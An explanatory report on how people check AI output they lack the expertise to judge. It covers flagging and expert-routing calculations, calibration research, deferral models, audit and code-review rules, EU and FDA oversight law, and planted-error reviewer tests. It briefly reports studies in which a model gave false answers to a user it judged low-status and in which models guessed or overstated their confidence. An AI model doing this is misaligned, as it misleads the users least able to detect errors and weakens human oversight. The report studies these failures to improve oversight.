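The biographies probably exaggerated the effect. Language models wrote many of them, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies caricature the people they describe. Few users introduce themselves this way, and all three models are now old. Still, some chatbots remember personal details between conversations, so a model may have similar information without the user repeating it. Chen and colleagues changed a model's factual claim by changing only its internal estimate of the user. Asked about travel to Hawaii, the model first offered direct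 and connecting flights. When the researchers set its estimate of the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

Lower accuracy does the most harm to people who can't detect the errors. Suppose a model is wrong 5% of the time, and a reviewer catches 10% of its errors and never rejects a correct answer. About 4.5% of the approved answers will be wrong. If the model's error rate rises to 8% because the reviewer seems less educated, about 7.3% of the approved answers will be wrong. A developer could reduce this risk by withholding any information about the reviewer's education or expertise until the model has finished the work. The estimate of what the reviewer knows would then be used only to decide which parts to mark for someone else to check.

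## Flagging the parts a reviewer cannot check

A *flag* is a mark telling a particular reviewer not to approve a part alone. An AI could decide where to put flags in four steps:

1. Split the output into parts, such as the layout, the access rules, the privacy notice and the tax calculation in the office manager's order.
2. Name the knowledge each part requires.
3. Estimate the chance that the part is wrong and the chance that this reviewer would notice.
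4. Leave the part as it is, explain it, supply a test the reviewer can run, or route it to an expert.

The first two steps are probably the easiest, but some errors are mismatches between parts, such as code that doesn't follow the privacy notice. The agent would have to flag both together and ask for someone who can check one against the other.

### When an expert is worth the cost

Let *p* be the chance that a part is wrong and *L* the loss if the error gets through. If an expert would detect the error with probability d_e and the reviewer with probability d_r, having the expert check the part instead of the reviewer prevents an expected loss of

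p × L × (d_e − d_r).

The last factor is the detection gap. Routing is worthwhile when the product exceeds the expert's cost.

Suppose the tax calculation has a 5% chance of being wrong and an error would cost the firm €20,000. The bookkeeper would detect 80% of errors and the manager 20%. The bookkeeper's check is worth 5% × €20,000 × (80% − 20%) = €600, well above a fee of €150. If an error would cost only €500, the check is worth €15 and the firm should skip it. The check breaks even when an error would cost €5,000.

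This assumes that errors the bookkeeper finds are cheap to fix, that the bookkeeper raises no false alarms, and that the bookkeeper replaces the manager. If both check the calculation instead and miss errors independently, adding the bookkeeper is worth €640, so the difference is small.

A cheaper option may catch most of the errors. Suppose the agent tells the manager to compare the rate with the one on the tax authority's website. This costs €10 of the manager's time and raises the manager's detection rate to 60%. A written explanation costs €5 and raises the detection rate to 30%.

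| Option | Detection rate | Cost | Net benefit if an error costs €20,000 | If it costs €5,000 | If it costs €500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the part | 20% | €0 | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Explain it | 30% | €5 | €95 | €20 | −€2.50 |
| Supply a test | 60% | €10 | €390 | €90 | €0 |
| Route it | 80% | €150 | €450 | €0 | −€135 |

*Constructed example with a 5% chance of error.*

With the test available, the bookkeeper costs €140 more and catches only another 20% of errors. That is worthwhile only if an error would cost more than €14,000, nearly three times the earlier break-even point. An agent that compares the expert with an unaided reviewer will therefore send too much work to experts.

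Mistakes in the estimates can easily suppress a flag. If the agent assumes the manager catches errors as often as the bookkeeper does, the detection gap is zero and no flag appears, however large the loss. Smaller mistakes multiply, so an agent that halves both the chance of error and the detection gap will value the €600 check at €150, which is exactly the bookkeeper's fee. Both mistakes are plausible because advanced models tend to underestimate how hard people find a question and to be overconfident about their own work.

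### Models' estimates of their own errors

The simplest flag would be for the model to say when it does not know something, but leading models often guess instead. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed 59% of the time when it did not know the answer to a factual question. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had measured 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, so the latest rate is far below the first but slightly above the second. These tests used short factual questions, and a model might do better or worse when asked to mark the doubtful parts of a long document.

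A model could also give a probability that its work is correct. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict, before attempting each of 1,140 Python tasks, whether they would solve it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from the ones they would fail.

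Overconfidence of this kind is partly fixable. If a model understates every chance of error by the same factor, it still ranks the parts correctly by risk, so a firm can send the riskiest few to an expert without relying on the percentages.

In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine tasks in a row, paying $1 for each success and charging $1 for each failure. The models could solve about half of the tasks. Claude Sonnet models learned from their failures to decline more tasks, and their profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed how many it accepted and roughly broke even. The models' decisions were approximately rational given their own confidence, so the problem was that their confidence estimates were inaccurate. An agent that overestimates its own ability could likewise apply the routing rule perfectly and still flag too little.

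Models' estimates of their own success may be less reliable on long tasks. Ten models worked through 499 software problems and estimated their chance of success after each step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, because their confidence slowly rose even on problems they eventually failed. Several of them distinguished successes from failures better when asked to reflect on the finished answer, which suggests asking an agent about its errors in a separate step after it has finished. However, all these models are at least a year old, and they estimated success on whole tasks rather than parts.

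Another model may be able to estimate errors about as well as the model that did the work. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained two large models to predict whether one of them, Llama3-70B, could answer questions from the MMLU test. Llama3-70B predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama's success with 78.2%. Llama seems to have had no useful information about its own abilities that Qwen lacked.

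A record of past mistakes helped. Xiao and colleagues trained one small model on the right and wrong answers of eight others. For two of those models, its predicted probabilities differed from the actual frequency of right answers by 2 or 3 percentage points on average, compared with about 20 points when the researchers asked an untrained model whether an answer was right. The trained predictor also worked well on models that weren't in its training data. It did less well on a new set of questions until the researchers adjusted its probabilities using 5% of the new data.

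A firm could apply this idea with a spreadsheet. If a bookkeeper has found errors in 6 of the agent's last 100 tax calculations, 6% is a sensible starting estimate of the chance that the next one contains an error, even if the agent's own estimate is 1%.

Past records are especially useful for errors a model makes confidently. A common way to measure uncertainty is to ask a model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. But if last year's tax rate is common in the training text, the agent may give it ten times out of ten. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring the uncertainty of individual passages, acknowledges that consistency-based measures give their lowest uncertainty scores when a model repeats the same false claim every time. The bookkeeper's records would still show that tax calculations often go wrong.

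### Helping people who cannot read the work

Once the agent has decided that a part needs attention, it has to choose between an explanation, a test and an expert. In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) compared several kinds of help for 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish who were judging Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance. Participants decided whether each of 20 translations was safe to share with a neighbour or needed a bilingual reviewer first. Half of the translations were safe.

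Participants first decided without help, and then again with one of four aids:

- *Highlights* marked likely errors in the Spanish text.
- An AI-written *explanation* assessed the quality of the translation.
- A *back-translation* put the Spanish into English again.
- A *question table* listed questions about the original, with one answer taken from the original and one from the back-translation.

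If the original instruction is to isolate for ten days and the table lists "ten days" and "two days", the reviewer can see the problem without knowing Spanish.

| Aid | Right decisions with the aid | Decisions changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 64.7% | 10.0% |
| Explanation | 69.3% | 13.3% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% |
| Question table | 76.5% | 7.8% |

*The last column is a share of all decisions.*

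All the aids except highlights clearly improved on the participants' first decisions. The question table beat both highlights and explanations, though its lead over back-translation could be due to chance. Highlights located the suspected error exactly, but in words the participants couldn't read. The two best aids turned the problem into a comparison of English texts, which the participants were competent to make. Checking a tax rate against an official website likewise gives the office manager a comparison they are competent to make.

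People rated the explanation as helpful as the question table, at 4.39 out of 5, but the explanation more often led them to abandon a correct decision. A developer who chose between the two by asking users would have missed this difference.

A test can also miss errors. The table had fewer than three questions per translation on average, so an error that none of them touched could survive, and the back-translation could itself introduce or hide an error. In most groups, participants remained better at recognising good translations than bad ones. That is a reason not to leave routing entirely to the reviewer, who may approve the parts that need an expert. But Ki and colleagues deliberately used an even split of good and bad translations. In ordinary work, where errors are rarer, unnecessary referrals would make up a larger share of routing mistakes.

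### What highlighted text does to reviewers

Many proposed flags mark where the AI is uncertain, regardless of what the reader can check. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three such flags with 192 people who had no medical occupation. Participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions with the help of GPT-4o mini's answers, half of which were wrong, and could follow links or search the web. One group saw no flags. The other three groups each saw one kind: a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or red shading on individual words.

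None of the displays improved accuracy, which ranged from 62% to 66%. The shading raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, about equally for right and wrong answers. People accepted 57.3% of the wrong answers with shading and 51.7% without any scores, so the detection rate appears to have fallen from 48% to 43%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word-level cues give people local reassurance, which makes them more likely to accept the answer.

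Scores for each step didn't increase agreement, but with them people clicked a link on 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. Participants may have treated the scores as a check in themselves and so looked elsewhere less often.

The model's scores were not corrected for overconfidence, so better scores might have helped more. The questions were also hard for lay people. One participant reported searching the web carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the answers right. Knowing that a sentence was 60% uncertain would not give this participant the medical knowledge to resolve the doubt. If a flag names a suitable expert, the reviewer at least knows what to do next.

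Highlights meant to help people check work can also make it look more reliable. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students verified a model's answers to maths and reading questions. They were faster when the answers highlighted the supporting facts, but the highlights also tended to make them believe an answer was right.

A function or a clause seems a better unit to flag than a whole document or a single word, and it is small enough to send to someone who can check it. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), many programmers said that one confidence score for a whole piece of code wouldn't help them find errors. One saw little difference between 80% and 90%, and another did not want "a sea of color".

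### Unmarked parts and ignored flags

Flagging one part may make the others look checked. Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found that warnings on some news headlines made the unmarked ones seem verified. *SpanUQ* raises the same concern about partly highlighted AI text, but as a warning to designers rather than an experimental result.

Suppose reviewers catch 30% of errors without flags. With flags, they catch only 10% of errors in unflagged parts, while experts catch 80% in flagged parts. The flagged parts would then have to contain about 29% of all errors for the overall catch rate to stay at 30%. The loss would be greatest in unflagged parts the reviewer knows well. The office manager was unlikely to find a missing legal right anyway, but might stop checking the layout if it wasn't flagged.

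Labelling every part could reduce this risk. The layout could be labelled "please check this yourself" and the tax calculation "needs a bookkeeper", so that reviewers would never mistake a missing warning for approval. Only a test with real reviewers could show whether they would read the labels as intended.

Too many flags can also lead a reviewer to ignore useful ones, a problem hospitals call alert fatigue. Clinicians often override on-screen warnings about drugs, and they have little reason to read each one carefully if most are irrelevant. The routing rule includes the bookkeeper's fee but not the effect of one flag on the manager's response to the next. If weak flags lead the manager to ignore half of all flags at random, the average net benefit of flagging the tax calculation falls from €450 to €225. An agent should therefore leave out flags that barely pass the rule, or put the most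 valuable ones first.

### Learning when to defer

Researchers have studied a similar decision under the name *learning to defer*, in which a system either gives its own answer or hands the question to a person. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, consider a language model whose answers each come with a confidence level. If an answer at that level has probability *h* of being right, and a wrong answer costs *c*, the system should defer when

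c × (1 − h) > M.

*M* is the expert's cost plus the expected cost of making later questions wait. If an error would lose €20,000 and has a 5% chance of occurring, the expected loss is €1,000. With no queue, *M* is €150, so the system sends the tax calculation to the bookkeeper.

The routing rule gave only €600 for the same check because it multiplies by the detection gap. Saketos and colleagues assume that experts are always right and that nobody else reviews the answer, which amounts to a gap of 1. Their rule would value the check at €1,000 even if the person approving the calculation were as good a bookkeeper as the expert. It therefore handles AI errors well but does not account for how well a particular reviewer can catch them.

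It does account for an expert's limited time, which the simple rule ignores. If ten calculations are already waiting for the bookkeeper, an eleventh delays everything that arrives after it. The system should then keep only the more valuable referrals. In the experiments, ignoring the queue did no harm when experts could answer immediately but became harmful when work piled up.

The system also has to learn *h* from the experts' answers, but when it accepts an answer without review, it gets no information about whether that answer was right. Suppose 10% of tax calculations are wrong and the bookkeeper checks the first five. There is a 59% chance that all five are correct. If they are, a system that relied only on this record would estimate the error rate at zero, stop sending calculations to the bookkeeper and receive no further evidence that could correct the mistake.

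Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a pessimistic estimate of accuracy that rises as reviews accumulate. With 1,000 rounds planned, their formula gives an estimate of only about 17% after five correct answers out of five, and about 92% after 100 out of 100. The system therefore consults the expert for much longer than it would if it used the raw accuracy, and for longest when an error would have serious consequences.

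Other work lets a system choose among several experts. Such a system could treat the office manager as one of them, with a low cost and a different detection rate for each kind of part. It would need data from the manager's past reviews, and someone new to the job has none. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) lists experts not seen in training as a subject for future work and cites Tailor et al. (2024), who have studied them.

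None of these experiments tested flags fitted to an individual reviewer. Ki and colleagues assigned their aids at random, and Villavicencio and colleagues gave everyone in a group the same display. Their results can help design the last step of the procedure, but they can't show whether an AI that estimates one person's competence would place its flags better than a simple rule such as "send all tax calculations to the bookkeeper".

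### A second AI as the expert

If the firm has no bookkeeper, it could ask another AI to check the calculation. This would be cheap enough to do even when the possible loss is small. In the earlier example, where an error costs €20,000, a second model that caught half of the errors for €1 would have a net benefit of €299. If the firm then corrected those errors, the remaining chance of error would be 2.5%, and the bookkeeper's check would still be worth €300, assuming the remaining errors were no harder to find.

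A different model can be a better judge than the one that did the work. When Xiao and colleagues showed their two large models the answers, Qwen2.5-72B was more accurate than Llama at predicting whether Llama's answers were right. They attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the correct answers. So people should choose the second AI for its knowledge of the subject, as they would a human expert.

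Models seem to be much weaker substitutes where experts rely on judgement. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. The researchers had scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test kept only 92 comparisons in which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

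The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. Each model's margin of error was about ten points either way, so even this result is hard to distinguish from chance. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time and resources to form a considered opinion. More effort might raise both scores.

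The 60% comes from preferences between proposals, so it is not a detection rate for errors in finished work such as tax calculations. The 77% is also relevant, because where experts often disagree with each other, paying one for an opinion may add less than the routing rule would suggest for a question with a clear answer.

A firm that uses a second AI to check the first needs to know how many errors that AI catches in each kind of part, just as it would with a human reviewer. The office manager can't judge this from a fluent report that lists no problems. One novice in the attrition experiment had agents criticise each other's work and still handed in a circular model. If both AIs learned last year's tax rate from similar training text, the second will approve the first one's mistake, and the manager may become more confident in the wrong rate.

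## Professional and legal rules for work beyond a reviewer's competence

Auditors often have to approve figures they couldn't have worked out themselves. A company's accounts may depend on how much oil is in a field or how long its pensioners will live, and auditing standards set out how an auditor may rely on a petroleum engineer or an actuary for such estimates. Software teams have similar arrangements for reviewing code, and lawmakers have begun to write rules for people who oversee AI.

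### Auditors and their specialists

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of listed companies in the US. Under its standard *AS 1210*, an auditor who hires an outside specialist has to assess the specialist's licence or certification, experience in the type of work, and reputation. The auditor should not use the work of anyone who lacks the necessary skill. AS 1210 defines a specialist as a person or firm, so on its wording an AI model can't be one.

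ISA 620, the international equivalent, also ties competence to the kind of work. The FRC's UK edition, *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 620* (2019), gives the example of an actuary who specialises in property insurance but knows little about pensions.

In January 2026, the IAASB, which sets international auditing standards, published a paragraph that explicitly bans using an unqualified expert (IAASB, 2026). According to the IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2026), the ban had been implicit, and several respondents to a consultation wanted a clear requirement. The new paragraph applies to audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

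ISA 620 requires an auditor who uses an expert, such as an actuary, to understand the expert's field only well enough to define the task and evaluate the result. PCAOB staff acknowledge in *Considerations for Audit Firms Using the Work of Specialists* (2025) that a specialist's work is often "not entirely transparent to the auditor". They add that an auditor evaluating the work of a company's own specialist does not have to redo it.

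An auditor who uses an expert's work still has sole responsibility for the audit opinion. Under ISA 620, a clean audit report must not mention the auditor's expert unless the law requires it, so an investor who reads the report can't tell which figures the auditor needed help to check.

### A pension valuation, step by step

One of the PCAOB staff's examples is a manufacturer that hires an actuary to calculate what it owes its pension plan. Suppose the company expects to pay $10 million a year for 20 years, starting a year from now. At a discount rate of *r*, the obligation in millions of dollars is

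10 × (1 − (1 + r)^−20) / r.

At 5%, this comes to $124.6 million. The auditor hires a second actuary to help evaluate the figure, and the work could go like this:

1. The auditor confirms that the second actuary is qualified, has experience with pensions and has no ties to the company that could affect their judgement.
2. The two agree who is responsible for the data, the assumptions and the method. Here the auditor takes the employee records and the actuary takes the rest.
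3. The auditor compares the records with the payroll. If 50 of 1,000 employees are missing and everyone's pension is similar, the true obligation is about $131.2 million, so the accounts understate it by $6.6 million.
4. The actuary evaluates the assumptions. A discount rate of 4% would raise the obligation to $135.9 million. At 5%, payments that last 22 years would raise it to $131.6 million.
5. The auditor reads the actuary's report and compares it with other evidence. If the report assumes few early retirements but the company has just announced an early-retirement scheme, one of them has to do more work.
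6. If they can't resolve the problem, the auditor may need another expert. Under ISA 620, the last resort is a modified opinion, which tells readers that the auditor did not get enough evidence.

The auditor can find the missing employees without actuarial training, and can compare the discount rate with published bond yields. But an auditor probably can't tell whether a life-expectancy table based on office workers suits people who worked in a foundry. If both actuaries choose the wrong table, the audit will probably miss the error. On the choice of table, the auditor is checking the specialist's qualifications and independence instead of the work itself.

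The office manager could do much the same with the tax calculation by asking a bookkeeper who regularly handles sales tax to check the rates, and personally confirming that every order is included.

### What inspectors find

PCAOB inspectors reopen a selection of finished audits each year. Their most serious category, Part I.A, covers audits where the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The inspections are therefore an unusually direct test of whether an approval was based on a proper check.

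In the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025), 39% of inspected audits fell into this category, down from 46% in 2023. The rate was 20% for the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) and 61% for firms outside the global networks that are small enough for the PCAOB to inspect only every three years.

These rates probably overstate how common the problem is, because inspectors choose many audits for their risk. In 2024, staff expected 37% of the audits chosen for risk to have a serious deficiency, compared with 19% of those chosen at random. The rates also cover all audit work, so they don't show how often auditors mishandle specialists.

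The PCAOB staff gave examples of failures in auditors' use of specialists. Some auditors merely filed a company specialist's report. Others had no specialist in an area they lacked the knowledge to audit. A third group tested the financial data a specialist had used but not the other data, such as geological measurements or the employee records behind a pension calculation. Comparing employee records with a payroll is well within an auditor's competence, so at least some of these failures came from skipping a check the auditor could have done.

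Results outside the US are no better. The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR) collects inspection results from 52 jurisdictions. In its *Survey of Inspection Findings 2025* (2026), 35% of inspected audits of listed companies and similar entities had at least one significant deficiency, up from 26% in 2022. Thomson Reuters' *Global Audit Regulators Report Slight Rise in Inspection Findings in 2025 Survey* gives the count as 292 of 836 audits and lists accounting estimates, which often need specialists, among the most common problem areas. The accounts may still have been correct, because failing to check a correct figure can count as a deficiency.

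### Code owners and certified reviewers

Software teams can assign each part of a change to a suitable reviewer automatically. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code, a team can list who is responsible for which files in a file called CODEOWNERS. When someone proposes a change to those files, GitHub requests a review from their owners. The team can also require the owners' approval before the change is added to the main version.

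The office manager's firm could list a web developer as the approver for the access rules, a lawyer for the privacy notice and a bookkeeper for the tax code. The manager could then approve a new layout alone, but a change to all four parts would need three more approvals. The list would serve the same purpose as a flag without requiring an AI to estimate what the manager knows.

The list assigns reviewers by file location, though, so if an agent writes the tax rate into a layout file, GitHub will send the change to the layout's owner. GitHub also doesn't test whether owners understand their files. When several people own a file, one owner's approval is enough, and it may come from whoever is least busy.

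Google requires proof of skill for one part of code review. *Software Engineering at Google* (2020), edited by Winters, Manshreck and Wright, describes three approvals that a code change needs. Another engineer must agree that the code is correct and understandable, an owner must agree that it belongs in that part of the codebase, and someone certified in the programming language must approve its style and use of the language. One person can give all three approvals. Engineers earn the certification, which Google calls "readability", by sending their own code to specially trained reviewers until it consistently meets the standard.

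The two requirements separate knowledge of a language from knowledge of a particular system. This is sensible because an expert in Python may know nothing about how Google bills its customers. But the certificate depends on how well people write code, and someone who writes clean code can still be poor at finding security flaws in other people's code.

Some evidence suggests that familiarity helps reviewers. In *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* (2015), Bosu, Greiler and Bird used a trained classifier to label 1.5 million review comments from five Microsoft projects as useful or not. People who had reviewed a file before made useful comments about twice as often as people seeing it for the first time. The share of useful comments also rose steeply during a reviewer's first year at Microsoft and then levelled off.

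A useful comment may only suggest a clearer name rather than identify an error, and a bug that everyone misses produces no comment. *Investigating Code Review Quality* (Kononenko et al., 2015) examined missed bugs at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and found that 54% of the reviewed changes had introduced bugs. Reviewers' experience and workload were both associated with how often this happened. Even a system that sends code to experienced reviewers therefore lets many errors through, especially if they have too much to review.

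### Human overseers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the company that develops such a system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Under Article 26, the company that uses the system must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority".

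The mention of authority matters because an employee who recognises a bad recommendation can't do much about it without permission to reject it. The Act includes no test of competence, so the company using the system decides who is competent. A company that gets this wrong could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI that forms part of certain regulated products, such as lifts, they start on 2 August 2028.

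The Act ties competence to a person and a system, so someone who counts as competent to oversee a system may be unable to judge some of its output. Suppose a hiring tool ranks applicants for an engineering job by their cover letters, references and answers to a programming test. An experienced recruiter who is well trained on the tool could reasonably count as competent to oversee it. The recruiter can judge the letters and references, but would probably miss an error in how the tool marked the programming answers.

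Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

These rules would not cover the office manager's order, because a customer database, a privacy notice and a sales-tax calculation are not high-risk uses. They would apply if the same manager used an AI to rank job applicants.

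### Medical software that a professional can check

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports clinical decisions from US medical device rules. Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* lists the conditions, one of which is that the software must be intended to let a health professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software to diagnose or treat a patient.

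Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that software that fails any of the exemption's conditions counts as a device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Software that analyses medical images fails a separate condition, so an AI that analyses mammograms can't use the exemption even if it explains its results well.

The FDA sets out its interpretation in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is not legally binding. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one issued on 6 January. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, which analysed the earlier version, the FDA recommends that, to meet the condition on independent review, developers state the software's intended use, the patients it is for, the inputs it needs and, in plain language, how they built and validated the algorithm.

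Software for urgent decisions may fail the condition, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), though the FDA did not define which decisions are urgent. The concern is that a doctor who could check a recommendation in an hour may have no real chance to do so in two minutes. The agency will also consider how automated the software is, according to the National Law Review.

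The condition concerns the software's intended purpose, so nobody assesses the individual doctor. A recommendation about a rare muscle disease could meet it because a neurologist can follow the reasoning, even if the doctor on duty is a dermatologist. Being able to see the basis for a recommendation also doesn't guarantee a good check. Physicians have given up right answers because a cited passage seemed to support the AI's wrong one.

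The guidance covers only software for professionals, so it doesn't apply when a patient asks a chatbot about a symptom, even though patients are the least able to review the basis of the answer. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the guidance also doesn't specifically mention AI.

### How the rules compare

| Rule | Who judges competence | What it is judged for | If it is lacking | Ordinary office use |
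|---|---|---|---|---|
| AS 1210 and ISA 620 | The auditor | A specialist and a type of work | The auditor can't use the work | Not covered |
| GitHub code owners | The team that writes the list | A set of files | The change waits for an owner, if the team requires it | Voluntary, for files kept on GitHub |
| Google's certificate | Trained reviewers | A programming language | Someone with a certificate must approve | Google's code only |
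| EU AI Act | The company using the AI | A person and a system | The company may face a fine | High-risk uses only |
| FDA exemption | Nobody, for an individual doctor | The intended professional users | The FDA regulates the software | Not covered |

Code ownership comes closest to matching each part of the work with a particular person, and is also the easiest to adopt. The audit standards do more to ensure that the expert is competent, but they would be too slow for most office work. If a firm took an hour to check a bookkeeper's credentials before asking a ten-minute tax question, it would soon stop consulting bookkeepers on such questions.

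None of the rules protects the office manager. Privacy and tax law still apply to the finished work, so the authorities can penalise the firm for a bad notice or a wrong rate. The risk of a penalty gives the firm a reason to have the work checked, but only if somebody there realises it needs checking.

### Whether a required signature means a real check

A common objection to rules like these is that people will sign without checking. Audit inspections show that this is a serious problem. Many inspected opinions lacked enough evidence, even though the profession has detailed standards and regular inspections.

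Incentives are partly to blame. PCAOB inspectors looked at 64 audits at each Big Four firm in the 2025 cycle, and these firms had an average of 818 listed clients in 2020–21. If those numbers are still roughly right, an audit has about an 8% chance of inspection in a given year. Suppose a proper check of a valuation costs $10,000, and an inspector who opens the file always notices if the auditor skipped it. Skipping the check then saves money unless a finding costs the firm more than $125,000. The threshold is lower for risky audits, which inspectors choose more often, but higher if inspectors might review only parts of the audit that don't include the valuation. Auditors have other reasons to check, including professional pride and the risk of lawsuits.

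Stricter rules on specialists seem to have had a modest effect. The PCAOB tightened its rules on specialists and accounting estimates for audits of financial years ending on or after 15 December 2020, and its staff then surveyed 17 firms. The PCAOB's *Evidence on the Initial Impact of New Requirements for Auditing Accounting Estimates* (2022) reports that about a third of the firms said the new rules had improved their practice. Most of the audit partners whom staff interviewed estimated that the extra work took less than 1% of audit hours, and many thought their teams now documented more of their reasoning.

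The share of audits that used a specialist employed by the audit firm also rose by 4.8 percentage points, mostly at smaller firms, while the hours these specialists spent on each audit did not clearly change. Having an expert on more audits is an improvement if those audits needed one, so the rules may have done more than produce paperwork. The staff caution that they can't be certain the rules caused the increase, because of other changes at the time, including the pandemic.

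Flook reports in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* that the Big Four's rate of serious deficiencies fell from 20% in the 2024 inspections to 8% in 2025. The next two largest firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, were still at 34% and 33%.

George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, doubts that audits improved that fast. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), Kramer calculates that earlier trends would have produced a rate of 14% to 17%, and puts the odds that chance explains the drop from 20% at about 1 in 14,000. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the PCAOB, and had meanwhile replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget. Kramer suspects that the board or the commission may have removed some of the inspectors' findings, but accepts that this is speculation because the process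 is confidential.

Better audits and more lenient inspections would both lower the published rate of bad audits. Inspectors are reviewers too, and nobody outside the PCAOB knows what share of bad audits they catch or report.

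## Measuring the mismatch with planted errors and expert re-review

It is hard to measure how well people review AI output because nobody has a complete list of the errors in it. The PCAOB's inspectors are similarly hard to assess because nobody has a list of all the bad audits. One solution is to plant known errors in the work and count how many the reviewer finds. Another is to have an expert recheck a random sample of the work the reviewer approved.

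### Planted errors in medical papers

Medical journals were already testing their reviewers with planted errors in the 1990s. Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned reports commented on an average of about two of the eight weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a clear difference to this number.

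Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, tested whether training helps. They recruited 609 reviewers for the BMJ, a leading medical journal, and sent them three papers, four to six months apart. Each was a published trial report to which the researchers had added nine major and five minor errors. After the first paper, one group attended a day-long workshop, another received a self-study package, and a third had no training. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, before any training.

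| Paper | No training | Workshop | Self-study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second, two to three months after training | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Third, about six months after training | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |

*Average number of major errors found, out of nine.*

Training helped reviewers find at most one more of the nine planted errors, and by the third paper the advantage was no longer statistically significant. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* reports a slightly more positive result, with averages of 3.25 errors found with training and 2.7 without. These averages seem to come from the third paper, with the two trained groups combined. The effect may therefore have lasted, but it was small, and Cochrane has little confidence in the evidence. The reviewers were more optimistic, and 81% of those asked after the workshop expected their reviews to improve.

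Most reviewers still reached the right verdict. On the second paper, 76% of the untrained group recommended rejection, although they had found fewer than a quarter of its major errors. One serious flaw is enough to reject a paper. Trisha Greenhalgh, who unknowingly reviewed a paper with planted errors for the BMJ, listed three fatal flaws, offered to look for more and stopped (*Peer review not yet sunk*, Greenhalgh and Wells, 2015). Counting the errors found would underrate such a reviewer. A test of people who review AI output can avoid this by asking for a verdict on every part of the output.

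### Separating skill from suspicion

These trials counted the errors reviewers found but not their false alarms. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured both, using an AI system of the same name that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on criteria such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos themselves, then saw the AI's scores and reasons, and rated how far they agreed with each. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with ones at least two points away. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had tampered with its scores.

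The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the scores that were about right. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors.

Whether 44% is good depends partly on how willing the experts were to object. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such judgements, separates willingness from skill. Suppose every part arouses some suspicion in a reviewer, who rejects any part above a personal threshold. Wrong parts arouse more suspicion on average, but some correct ones also look odd. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both, the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

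d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A reviewer who rejects wrong and correct parts equally often has a d′ of 0.

For the EduPanel experts, z(44%) is −0.15 and z(10%) is −1.28, so d′ is about 1.1. If they had lowered their threshold until they rejected 30% of correct scores, they would have caught about 73% of the errors with no more skill. The people who questioned GPT-3.5 had a d′ of about 0.6, but the tasks were too different for more than a rough comparison.

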